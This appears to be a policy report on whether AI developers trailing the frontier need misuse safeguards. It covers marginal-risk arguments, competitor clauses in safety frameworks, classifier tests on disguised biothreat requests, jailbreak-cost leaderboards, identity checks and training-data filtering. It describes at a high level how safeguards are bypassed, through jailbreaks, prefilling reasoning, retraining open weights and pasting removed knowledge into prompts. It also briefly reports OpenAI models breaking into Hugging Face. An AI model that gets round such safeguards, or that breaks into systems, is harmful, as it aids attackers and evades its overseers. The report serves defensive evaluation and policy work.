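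GLM-5.3 can be roughly compared with Claude Mythos Preview because it built exploits almost as often in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, while Z.ai limited GLM-5.3 to selected partners for two weeks and then released it to everyone. Reaching this level made Z.ai more careful than it had been with GLM-5.2, so being behind explains part of the gap. But Z.ai's precautions were still much weaker than Anthropic's, and its delay in reaching that level can't explain the remaining difference.

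Being behind could still have influenced the decision in another way. Z.ai presented open access as a challenge to Anthropic's restricted access, and argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have these tools too. A company trying to win users from a stronger rival has a reason to offer what the rival won't. Z.ai may also believe its own argument, in which case it would have made the same choice if it had been ahead.

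The safety scores give a rough idea of how much of the gap lag could explain. On the two misuse-related domains, the leaders average 2.32, Meta and xAI 1.18, and the other four companies 0.18, a total gap of 2.14 points. More than half of that, 1.14 points, is between the leaders and Meta and xAI, which are in the same country as the leaders, also keep their models closed, and seem to be close to them in capability. Lag could explain some of the remaining 1.00 points (47%), but so could country and open release.

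Based on these figures, lag probably explains well under half of the gap in risk assessment and published policy. This estimate depends on Meta and xAI being close to the frontier, and lag could explain more of the gap if their public scores overstate their capabilities. The estimate also treats letter grades as exact measurements, though they are only approximate.

How well a model's safeguards withstand attack probably depends more on whether its weights are public than on how far behind its developer is. Anyone with GLM-5.3's weights can write the start of its reasoning or retrain it, and the same would be true of later models if Z.ai caught up with the leaders and kept publishing its weights.

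## Do weak safeguards matter if a stronger model is already available?

A follower can argue that its safeguards hardly matter because an attacker will want the best model available, and a leader has already released a better one. If the follower withdrew its model, the attacker would lose nothing. By this reasoning, releasing the model added no danger, and money spent on safeguarding it would do more good elsewhere.

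This argument is about marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what is already possible without it. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), calls marginal risk a generally sensible measure. It is easier to estimate than absolute risk, because catastrophes are too rare to give reliable probabilities.

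Meta, a follower, built the idea into its February 2025 safety framework, under which a model poses "critical" risk only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this definition excludes any model that only matches existing ones, though Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies it.

### What an attacker can actually obtain

A stronger model is no use to an attacker if it refuses to help. The right baseline is therefore the best help the attacker can get despite any safeguards.

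Suppose 1,000 people want a model's help with an attack, and the leading developer's safeguards stop 95% of them, so 50 get help. If a follower then releases an equally capable model with no safeguards, all 1,000 can get help, 950 more than before. The release would make no difference only if the leader's model had no safeguards either.

A criminal only needs a model that is capable enough for the crime. If last winter's leading models could already break into a certain company's network, a follower's equally capable model without safeguards is more useful to the criminal than a much better model that refuses to help.

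A follower's argument that its weak safeguards matter little is stronger when the leaders' safeguards are weak too. FAR.AI estimates that an unguarded model saves an attacker less than $300 compared with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but more than $14,000 compared with Claude Fable 5. Using an unguarded model also removes the risk of losing an account. The strength of the argument can vary by subject, since Gemini's safeguards seem to hold up better on biology than on chemistry.

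Attackers can also combine models. Williams and colleagues point out that two models with different strengths may do more harm together than either could alone. For example, an attacker could use a leading model with safeguards for the innocent-looking programming work and a follower's unguarded model for the parts the leading model refuses. The weaker model then adds risk even though the stronger one is available.

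### A delay of five months

Suppose a leading developer releases a model with safeguards, and a follower releases an equally capable model without them five months later. A five-month lag is within the measured range.

| Period | What attackers can use |
|---|---|
| Before month 0 | Older models |
| Months 0 to 5 | Older models, or the leader's new model if they can get past its safeguards |
| From month 5 | The follower's model, with no safeguards to get past |

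The leader's safeguards delay attackers by five months at most. The delay is shorter if someone finds a reliable jailbreak in month 2, or if the follower catches up on hacking sooner than on other skills.

A five-month delay matters more than it sounds, because it recurs with every generation of models. If leaders always guard their models and followers always match them five months later, attackers are permanently five months behind. If the harm attackers could do doubles every year as models improve, the delay keeps that harm at any moment to 2^(−5/12), or about 75%, of what it would be if leaders had no safeguards. If the harm doubles every four months, the figure is 42%.

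A follower's safeguards usually delay misuse less, because attackers need only one unguarded model. Suppose three followers plan to release equally capable, unguarded models in months 5, 6 and 7.

| Followers that add effective safeguards | When attackers get an unguarded model |
|---|---|
| None | Month 5 |
| Only the month 6 follower | Month 5 |
| Only the month 5 follower | Month 6 |
| The month 5 and month 6 followers | Month 7 |
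| All three | When some other developer releases one |

Each follower can truthfully say that its own safeguards would make little difference, even though safeguards at all three would make a large difference. This is a better argument for a follower than pointing to the leader's guarded model, but it only shows that a follower achieves little by acting alone.

These timelines assume that attackers switch at once to the least protected model, but Williams and colleagues doubt this. Some attackers won't know which model that is and may stick with a well-known but less capable one. Others will struggle to switch from a hosted model to an open one, because running an open model takes suitable computers and some technical skill. The leader's safeguards would therefore still stop some people after month 5. A second unguarded model also adds risk, because it reaches people who never found the first.

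### Clauses that let leaders lower their guard

A follower's unguarded release can also affect what the leaders do. Williams and colleagues found in October 2025 that at least six of thirteen published safety frameworks, including those of all three leaders, referred to marginal risk relative to competitors. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since revised theirs.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 has the most explicit clause. It says that if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" (quoted by Williams and colleagues). OpenAI would first have to confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It would also have to announce the change, remain more protective than the other developer, and share information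 to prove it.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism almost immediately. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. But in August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a new version was coming, so the clause may have changed.

Google DeepMind attaches fewer conditions. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company can consider other public models when deciding whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. If similar models have few protections, the company writes, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". The passage doesn't require the company to announce such a judgement or to stay ahead of the competitor. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the framework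 for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

Anthropic has changed its position the most. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Even then, the policy allowed an exception. If a competitor crossed a danger threshold without equivalent measures, Anthropic wrote, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards".

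Anthropic dropped the general promise in February 2026. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It added that this had not yet happened.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, sets out what the whole industry should do but says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also lets Anthropic defend a decision to proceed by "keeping in mind the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints directors, must approve the risk report. The report must also compare competitors' protections with Anthropic's own and describe what the company has done to encourage regulation. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that such reports let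 Anthropic signal that the industry's risk is too high even when the company decides to proceed.

Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its current safeguards against known chemical and biological weapons, including classifiers, regardless of what competitors do. Its policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. In the February version, Anthropic also promised a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that was clearly better and that it could adopt at similar cost.

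Axios reported that reviewers for the AI Safety Index described the weaker pause pledges at the leaders and Meta as "moving the goalposts". The leaders have also tightened some precautions. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it has paused internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. But OpenAI made these changes after its own models broke into Hugging Face, so they don't show how it would respond to a careless competitor.

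### How small reductions add up

According to Williams and colleagues, before using one of these clauses a leader has to judge that the competitor's model is dangerous enough to count, that its safeguards are weaker than the leader's, and that lowering the leader's safeguards would not meaningfully raise total risk.

Companies find it hard to judge whether even their own models need stronger safeguards. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards before it had determined whether the model needed them. Competitors' claims are even less reliable. DeepSeek's own figures showed its V4 Pro model about six months closer to the frontier than CAISI's tests did, so a leading developer that relied on DeepSeek's figures could have relaxed its safeguards six months too early.

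Comparing safeguards is easier when the competitor publishes its model's weights, since anyone can test the model. With a closed model, a leading developer can't see measures such as account reviews and may wrongly conclude that the competitor has none.

Total risk can climb even if every company judges correctly. Suppose 400 people a year look for help with an attack, 100 from one follower and 100 from each of three leaders. The follower has no safeguards and each leader stops 95 of its 100, so 115 people get help. If the leaders then take turns relaxing their safeguards a little, that number rises.

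| Decision | People who get help | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 115 | |
| Leader A stops 85 instead of 95 | 125 | 8.7% |
| Leader B does the same | 135 | 8.0% |
| Leader C does the same | 145 | 7.4% |
| Leader A stops 75 instead of 85 | 155 | 6.9% |
| Leader B does the same | 165 | 6.5% |
| Leader C does the same | 175 | 6.1% |

No single decision raises the number of people who get help by as much as 9%. Every leader remains far more protective than the follower and could plausibly claim to meet OpenAI's conditions. Yet together the decisions raise that number by 52%. Each step also looks less harmful than the last, because the leader compares it with a larger total.

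Williams and colleagues call this gradual rise a "boiling frog" dynamic. They also describe a faster "race to the bottom", in which one careless company prompts the others to cut their safeguards together. They find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had caused more deaths.

The table assumes that people stay with the model they tried first. If everyone switched to the follower's model, all 400 would already be getting help, and the leaders' cuts would not raise that number. The case for these clauses therefore depends heavily on how many attackers switch, and there seems to be no published estimate of that.

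A company that lowers its safeguards also takes a legal risk. Williams and colleagues argue that after recognising a danger and guarding against it, the company will struggle to claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

### What the delay buys in cyber

In cybersecurity, defenders can use the months before a follower catches up to find and fix software flaws. Anthropic gave trusted defenders this kind of head start by offering Mythos Preview only to them. Some of the benefit is permanent, because a flaw fixed on a machine stays fixed after attackers get similar tools.

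Finding a flaw is only the start, though. Someone has to write a patch, and then everyone who uses the software has to install it. Suppose the share of machines still vulnerable halves every h months. After five months, the share left is

2^(−5/h).

| Time for the vulnerable share to halve | Still vulnerable after five months |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 3% |
| 5 months | 50% |
| 12 months | 75% |

These rates are invented, but they illustrate how much the benefit of a delay can vary. A web browser that updates itself is probably near the top of the table, and old hospital equipment near the bottom. A patch can make things worse for people who are slow to install it, because it shows attackers where the flaw is. In CAISI's exploit tests, the models received the patch as part of the task.

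Leaders can also waste the delay by blocking defenders along with attackers. They need to verify who the defenders are and give them early access. If only a few large firms get access, hospitals and small software projects will get their first capable tool at the same time as criminals, when the follower releases its model.

### What the delay buys in biology

Defenses against a new pathogen, such as vaccines, treatments and better disease surveillance, mostly take longer than five months to put in place. The first Covid-19 vaccines reached the public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. That was exceptionally fast, and the vaccine makers knew which virus they were targeting.

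A government could make some preparations in five months, such as tightening the screening of DNA orders or telling laboratories what to watch for. Anthropic says that if its models could help develop novel weapons, it will identify the most worrying routes and give policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to them early. The recommendations will help only if someone acts on them before an unguarded model becomes available.

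A hacking model becomes somewhat less useful after a year, as people fix the flaws it can exploit, but a model that can guide someone through making a pathogen stays just as useful unless someone develops a countermeasure. A follower's safeguards therefore matter more in biology, where a leader's delay mostly postpones the danger.

In *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?* (May 2025), Steven Adler, who used to lead dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, argued that other developers would match Claude Opus 4 within months, and that one of them might publish the weights. Anthropic had just said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons. DeepSeek had roughly matched OpenAI's o1 about four months after OpenAI previewed it. Adler thought this did little harm because the new ability was general reasoning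 rather than anything specifically dangerous.

Much of what Adler feared has probably happened since. The Next Web reports that SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and cyber tasks. If that is right, an open model with at least the biological knowledge of Claude Opus 4 has existed since June 2026 or earlier.

Adler also considers why such a model might do less harm than feared. Few people want to use biological weapons, and laboratory materials may be harder to get than advice. He doesn't find this very reassuring, partly because Anthropic's tests covered acquiring materials. Still, an evaluation on a computer can't show whether a beginner with good instructions would succeed in a laboratory.

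### The laboratory trial of novices

The best evidence on that point is Panoplia Laboratories' randomised trial, published in 2026, which tested mid-2025 models with 153 novices. On the main outcome, 5.2% of the novices who could use the models succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

This result supports the view that weak safeguards matter less than people fear. If leading models didn't help novices in the laboratory, an equally capable model without safeguards wouldn't either. A follower four to eight months behind would have reached that level around the start of 2026, so the result is mildly reassuring about followers' models from that time.

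However, very few people succeeded. The percentages fit four successes among 77 people and five among 76. A rough 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.2 to 2.8, so the result is consistent with the models making success much less likely or almost three times as likely. A trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%.

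Both leaders and followers have also released much stronger models than the ones tested, and the AI Safety Index found no uplift trial on any of the nine current models it graded. We also can't infer much from a trial of novices about trained biologists, who already have the practical skills and may lack only a few pieces of knowledge. The trial is good evidence against the idea that a mid-2025 chatbot could turn almost anyone into a competent virologist, but it is weak evidence about what an unguarded model would do for a skilled team in late 2026.

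### Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2

Weak safeguards can also help defenders, as they did in July 2026 when Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 because leading American models had blocked its requests. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Defenders can also use an open model in an emergency without first applying for permission.

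Mistral argues more broadly for openness, telling Axios that businesses can build the controls they need into an open model and that it is risky to let a handful of companies decide in private what is safe for everyone else.

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls Delangue's claim overstated. He says attackers move faster than defenders, and that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week while a hospital cannot. Hugging Face was also an unusually capable victim, and few hospitals could set up GLM-5.2 in the middle of an attack.

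One incident isn't enough to tell whether attackers or defenders gain more from unguarded models. Public examples are probably skewed towards cases where defenders benefited, because a company that fought off an attack has good reason to explain how, while attackers rarely disclose which model they used.

Leading developers could have met Hugging Face's need by vetting security teams in advance and giving them a model with fewer restrictions. Until they do this quickly and widely, defenders will have a good reason to prefer a follower's model. But that reason applies only to cyber work. Hugging Face didn't need help with pathogens, so a follower could filter dangerous biology out of its training data and still leave its model open to security teams.

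## What could outside suppliers provide?

A follower that wants to prevent misuse can get classifiers, capability tests, attacks that test safeguards, identity checks, account reviewers, warnings about new threats and filters for training data from other organisations. Many of these products come from moderating ordinary offensive content, and there is much less evidence that they stop serious misuse.

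### Classifiers on offer

Classifiers are the easiest of these to get. Some have a fixed list of forbidden categories, such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* contrasts these with classifiers that apply whatever written policy the operator supplies. A fixed list is quicker to set up, but a company that wants to forbid different content has to retrain the classifier.

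Shieldstral, a three-billion-parameter model that Mistral released in August 2026, follows a written policy. It runs on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory and is free for commercial use. Mistral taught it to tell similar policies apart by having a language model rewrite harmless text in pairs, so that each version broke one policy but not a closely related one (*Introducing Shieldstral*, 2026). Mistral's published tests cover text safety, images, refusals and new policies.

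OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard also takes a written policy, but it shows its reasoning, so the operator can see why it flagged something. Maginative reports that the larger version scored 46.3% on OpenAI's internal test and GPT-5 scored 43.2%. Accuracy on a single policy is higher than these scores, because an item counts as correct only if the classifier judges it correctly under every one of several policies. With five policies and independent errors, a classifier that was right 86% of the time on each would score about 47%.

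Alibaba, itself a follower, offers a family of free classifiers called Qwen3Guard. There are also specialist biology classifiers. Kim (2026) describes one in *Constitutional BioGuard* and warns users not to rely on it alone for high-stakes decisions.

A follower that doesn't want to run its own classifier can call one over the internet. Mistral lists its hosted text service, Moderation 2, as free. Cloud companies that host models also sell filters, such as Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails. Both products' standard categories mostly cover content such as hate, sexual material and violence, though Amazon's customers can also describe topics to block. There seems to be no public test of how well either product stops serious requests about weapons.

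### Connecting a classifier to a hosted model

A follower could put Shieldstral in front of its own hosted model. Mistral doesn't host Shieldstral, so the follower would download it, run it on its own server and write the policy. Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* explains that each call to the classifier contains an instruction on how strict to be, a yes-or-no question and the text to judge. The question might be whether the text gives meaningful help with making a biological weapon.

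When a user sends a message, the follower's software passes it to Shieldstral before the main model sees it. Shieldstral produces a number for "yes" and a number for "no", and the software turns them into a score between 0 and 1:

s = e^(z_yes) / (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no)).

If the "yes" number is higher by 2, the score is 0.88. The software compares the score with a threshold, normally 0.5. If the score is above the threshold, the software can block the message or send it for closer review. If the score is below it, the main model writes an answer, and Shieldstral scores the question and answer together before the user sees the answer.

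Checking an answer takes time, so OpenAI sometimes runs its slower internal classifier alongside the conversation and intervenes afterwards. This keeps the service fast, but the user may read a dangerous answer before the classifier finishes.

The follower then has to tune the threshold. Mistral suggests 0.3 for a strict service and 0.7 for a permissive one. In one of its examples, a request for a scary story on a children's learning site scores 0.531, so a threshold of 0.3 would block it but 0.7 would not. For weapons requests, the follower needs a set of dangerous and harmless examples that experts have labelled and that resemble its own traffic. It can then count how many of each a given threshold would block. It also makes sense to run the classifier on live traffic for a while without blocking anything, to see how many requests it flags.

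The programming is probably the easy part. Mozilla.ai's page *gpt-oss-safeguard* documents its ready-made connector for OpenAI's classifier. The follower still needs experts for the policy and the labelled examples, and it has to repeat the tuning whenever it changes the policy, because new wording shifts the scores.

### How free classifiers did on biology

LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, tested six free classifiers a few days after Shieldstral's release. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* describes 40 routine research tasks and 33 requests that concealed a biosecurity threat. Many came with genetic sequences or other data files. The table shows the four classifiers with the clearest published figures.

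| Classifier | Threats caught | Routine tasks refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 76% | 55% | +21 points |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 24% | 28% | −3 points |
| Nemotron (NVIDIA) | 9% | 12% | −3 points |
| Shieldstral, strictest setting | 24% | Over 50% | Below −26 points |

A classifier that raised alarms at random would have a difference of about zero. Only Llama Guard 4 did clearly better. Its difference was 21 points, but with so few tasks the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 42. It may also have succeeded for the wrong reason, since it mostly flagged the threats as misuse of computer code. Its weapons category flagged legitimate research 34 times and threats three times.

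Adjusting Shieldstral's threshold would not help, because the model rated a random threat as more dangerous than a random routine task only 41% of the time. The task it rated most dangerous was a routine request about Salmonella genetics.

These were deliberately hard cases, and many of the classifiers were trained mainly on ordinary language. LatchBio gave Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard a policy of only three sentences, and it tested the classifiers on requests without answers. The leading developers' services had trouble with such cases too. LatchBio had earlier found that services from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all tended to refuse routine requests more often than disguised threats.

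Still, the results show that a classifier can do well on ordinary harmful content and poorly on biological threats. The model card for *constitutional bioguard response*, another free classifier, reports that the classifier WildGuard caught 90% of harmful answers in a general test. LatchBio's totals imply that WildGuard caught only about a third of the biological threats in LatchBio's test.

Filters can do better on direct questions. SecureBio tested Gemini 3.1 Pro before and after Google added a service-level filter, and found that refusals of dangerous biology questions rose by almost 30% while the model answered as many harmless questions as before. However, Google built the filter for its own model, and SecureBio has not yet tested how well it resists jailbreaks. No free classifier seems to have a comparable result from an independent tester.

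### Ten real alarms among ten thousand

Even a very good classifier creates a lot of work. Suppose a hosted model handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 10 are malicious. A classifier catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Each day it raises

10 × 0.95 ≈ 10 true alarms, and

9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000 false alarms.

About one alarm in a thousand is real. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each alarm, the day's alarms take more than 830 hours, which is about 120 people working seven-hour shifts. The company could automatically block every flagged message without review, but then the malicious users would keep their accounts and could try again with different wording.

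Changing the threshold exchanges one kind of error for the other. The rates below are invented, like those above.

| Setting | Malicious conversations caught | Harmless ones flagged | True alarms a day | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 99% | 1% | 9.9 | 100,000 |
| Medium | 95% | 0.1% | 9.5 | 10,000 |
| Permissive | 80% | 0.01% | 8 | 1,000 |

A second, slower classifier can sort the alarms before anyone reads them, as OpenAI's reasoning model does for biology. If it kept 95% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones, reviewers would see about 9 true alarms and 100 false ones, which two people could handle. But if it performed as gpt-oss-safeguard did in LatchBio's test, reviewers would see about 2 true alarms and 2,750 false ones, a slightly lower proportion of true alarms than without the second classifier.

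Looking at accounts instead of single conversations also helps. Suppose the 10 million conversations came from 500,000 accounts with 20 each. If false alarms occurred at random, fewer than one innocent account would have three or more of them. In practice, false alarms cluster in certain accounts. A virologist may set off the classifier every working day, so someone has to distinguish the virologist from an attacker.

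Reviewing alarms takes expertise, and sharing would help most with that. A small follower with 100,000 conversations a day and the same rates would get about 100 false alarms a day and one real case every 10 or 11 days. One or two people could read them all, but they would need to understand virology, hacking and several languages, and to stay alert through about a thousand false alarms for every real case. A shared team for 20 such companies would need about 24 people on duty each day. It would be no cheaper per alarm, but it could employ a specialist in each field and would see about two real cases a day. With the companies' permission, it could also notice when one person tries several models in turn.

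Any follower can download a classifier today, and better software would reduce the number of alarms. Hiring people who can judge the remaining alarms would be much harder, so a shared review team could help a follower more than another free classifier.

### Reviewers, identity checks and shared warnings

According to NTI's *Risky Business*, OpenAI's automated systems and human experts watch continuously for violations and can suspend accounts. A follower could buy some of this labour from outsourcing firms such as Accenture and Teleperformance, which already supply moderators to social networks, though that work rarely requires expertise in biology. ROOST, the non-profit that helped release gpt-oss-safeguard, aims to provide free moderation consoles, policy templates and test data, but a follower would still have to find the staff. No supplier seems to sell specialist misuse review to several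 AI developers at once.

Reviewers can't do much if a banned user can just open another account. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) therefore combines bans with identity checks. Suppose an attacker needs answers to 200 suspicious questions, the company bans an account after 20 of them, and each new verified identity takes two days to obtain. The attacker needs ten accounts, and replacing nine of them adds 18 days. If a new account took two minutes, the bans would add only 18 minutes.

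Companies such as Persona and Jumio sell checks of identity documents and faces. There seems to be no public evidence on how much such checks delay people trying to misuse AI. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring the delay by having a separate team try to get around the checks. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) lists the known weaknesses: people can use stolen identities, the checks raise privacy concerns, and they may shut out legitimate users who want to stay anonymous. Blocking sanctioned countries is even weaker, because users can disguise their location.

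Identity checks also don't show whether a user has a good purpose. A follower that wanted its model to answer researchers' questions about sensitive biology would need to confirm where they work and what they work on. SecureBio's test set includes 149 questions that SecureBio thinks a model should answer for verified researchers but refuse for the general public. Without such checks, a follower has to give both groups the same answer.

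Shared warnings could spare followers from having to discover every attack themselves. The Frontier Model Forum recommends secure networks through which companies, governments and others can report suspicious activity and new ways of misusing models. It says the need for trust between organisations, privacy law and commercial secrecy make these networks hard to build, particularly across borders.

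Outside researchers who find a jailbreak often have nowhere to report it. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* proposes an independent clearing house that would receive reports, grade them and pass them to every affected developer. A warning helps only if the follower can act on it, and few small companies could match the hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' example, which adds newly found jailbreaks to its training data and updates its models every 24 hours.

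### Buying tests

Followers can get basic capability tests for free, but some are flawed. WMDP-Bio, a widely used multiple-choice test, covers knowledge related to biological weapons. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) found that always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. A follower that used the test without correcting for this could conclude that a harmless model was dangerous. Even a corrected version tests factual knowledge, not whether a model can guide someone through laboratory work.

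Some suppliers run more specialised tests. Peterson, Danfora and colleagues (2025), from the firms Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group, describe a pilot of the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark, which aims to measure the biosecurity risk a particular model poses. Irregular tests hacking ability, and Panoplia Laboratories has run a laboratory trial with novices. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers hire outside assessors to design tests in specialised fields or to add capacity during busy periods. Both reasons apply strongly to a small follower that releases a few models a year and can't keep a team of virologists employed between releases.

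Government institutes such as AISI and CAISI also test followers' models at public expense. These tests often come after the weights are public, too late to affect the release.

Several outside groups test safeguards. SecureBio has a question set, BioTIER, that developers can request access to. Its 542 prompts, written by PhD-level experts, consist of 398 questions that a model should refuse to answer for the general public and 144 harmless questions that it should answer. When SecureBio tested 52 models, refusal rates on the dangerous questions ranged from under 10% to almost 100%, and the best open-weight model refused less than half. Almost every model answered nearly all the harmless questions, so a follower could probably refuse many more dangerous questions before ordinary users noticed.

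FAR.AI tests models' resistance to jailbreaks and has estimated the cost of defeating several models' safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that an attack costing $58 to develop worked against Grok 4.5 in every field tested, and one costing $24 worked in cyber. An attack counted as working if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests.

Clymer and colleagues explain how a developer could use results like these to decide whether a model is safe enough. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and a red team records how long it takes to get each one answered. The developer compares that time with the time the answers would save an attacker. If an attack needs 50 answers and each takes four hours to extract, the attacker must spend 200 hours getting them. If the answers save only 150 hours of other research, the model isn't worth using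 for the attack.

They define a novice attacker as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. Even for the two best-protected models, FAR.AI's lower bound of about $14,000 is within that budget. Passing FAR.AI's test is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than failing it is of danger.

### Two proposed standards

A follower that buys a test still needs to know what result is good enough. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to publish an advanced model's weights, so one company could publish the weights of a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Two newer proposals deal with part of this problem by setting out how to judge safeguards.

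FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards in July 2026. Version 1.0 defines common attacks that a model should withstand, all of which other developers already defend against in their products. Known methods could therefore have protected a model that fails. FAR.AI intends the standard as a minimum, so a model that passes may still have other weaknesses. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, or use it to decide which models to test more closely. For now it is a proposal from a non-profit, which also runs the tests behind the accompanying leaderboard.

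GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* is about what developers should report. It makes seven recommendations.

| Recommendations | What developers should do |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Report results on shared tests, by type of biological risk and with the rate of wrongful refusals. Report in a standard way how easily users can get past the safeguards and what the model can then do. |
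| 3 | Judge the safeguards separately for each main way of offering the model. |
| 4 and 5 | Say how safeguards will tighten as the model becomes more helpful for biological misuse, and how new findings will lead to a fresh assessment. |
| 6 and 7 | Give vetted researchers trusted access as models improve, with extra oversight wherever restrictions are looser. |

The third recommendation would change followers' reporting the most. People can use a model such as GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's own service, through other companies that host it, or by downloading it. A single safety result for "GLM-5.2" could be accurate for one of these routes and badly wrong for the others.

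GovAI says its recommendations are incomplete. Today's evaluations mostly cover the model itself and leave out access controls and monitoring after release, so GovAI sketches how future tests could combine all three into overall "safeguard levels". The report received extensive feedback but was not formally peer reviewed. Neither proposal is binding on companies.

### What still works once the weights are public

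Most of these services protect only hosted models. The main exception is a free training-data filter that EleutherAI, a research group, developed with AISI.

| Service | Some suppliers | Free or sold | Effect once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | Mistral, OpenAI, Meta, cloud hosts | Both | Work only where a host chooses to run them |
| Capability tests | AISI, CAISI, Irregular | Public funding or paid work | Can inform the decision to release, but block nothing afterwards |
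| Attacks on safeguards | FAR.AI, SecureBio, Gray Swan | Varies | Can improve built-in refusals, which users can remove |
| Identity checks | Persona, Jumio | Sold | Work only on hosted services |
| Account review | Outsourcing firms, with ROOST's software | Staff sold, software free | Works only on hosted services |
| Shared warnings | Frontier Model Forum, proposed clearing house | No public price | Can alert defenders, but cannot fix downloaded copies |
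| Training-data filters | EleutherAI and AISI | Free | Remain in every copy until someone retrains it |

Companies that host a follower's open model can still add classifiers, identity checks and review, so suppliers could sell to them as well as to the developer. These safeguards would protect people who use the model through those companies, but would not stop an attacker with a private copy.

Some protections outside the model also remain. An attacker who has instructions for making a pathogen may still need to order DNA, and suppliers can screen the order and the customer. The Frontier Model Forum suggests AI developers could help by sharing what they learn about misuse and improving the screening software. In July 2025, the Forum noted that no law required this screening and that some DNA suppliers didn't do it.

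### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tested the filter by training several language models from scratch, with and without text related to dangerous biology. The filter first searches each document for key terms. If it finds at least two, a small classifier determines whether to remove the document. More than 90% of documents never reached the classifier, so the filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

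Filtering all the data took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips. At $4 an hour per chip, that is about $11,500. If the cost grew in proportion to the data, filtering 50 times as much would cost about $580,000. Most followers could afford that, but the filter has to run before the main training begins, so a company that keeps improving an existing base model, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, can't add it later.

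The filtered models scored much lower on tests of dangerous biology, and no better than chance on one version, but did no worse in unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on biology papers. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 training steps, while users can typically undo other safeguards within a few hundred. Training on ordinary encyclopaedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, so a business could adapt a filtered model without accidentally undoing the protection. The same training quickly undid the rival safeguards in the study.

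*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of a ten-thousand-step attack at about $50. The attacker would also need suitable text and the skill to train a model, which may be a bigger obstacle than the money.

Pasting the missing information into the prompt is even easier. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a relevant scientific abstract, they answered questions about it well. Another safeguard, which scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text, prevented this, but nothing the researchers tested withstood retraining combined with pasted text. They add that someone who can find the right document may not need much help from the model. This is more reassuring about single facts than about long projects, where a model could help combine many documents.

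Maiwald and colleagues experimented with protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. They removed viral proteins from the training data and compared filtered and unfiltered models of several sizes. Larger unfiltered models were much better than smaller ones at predicting the effects of mutations. In filtered models, the improvement with size was only 36% as large for viral proteins but 99% as large for other proteins, so the filter had more effect on larger models.

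The protection worked mostly on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and had almost no effect on the influenza family. Maiwald and colleagues could restore the lost abilities of even the largest model for about $80. The cost rose with model size, which is encouraging, but the largest model had only three billion parameters.

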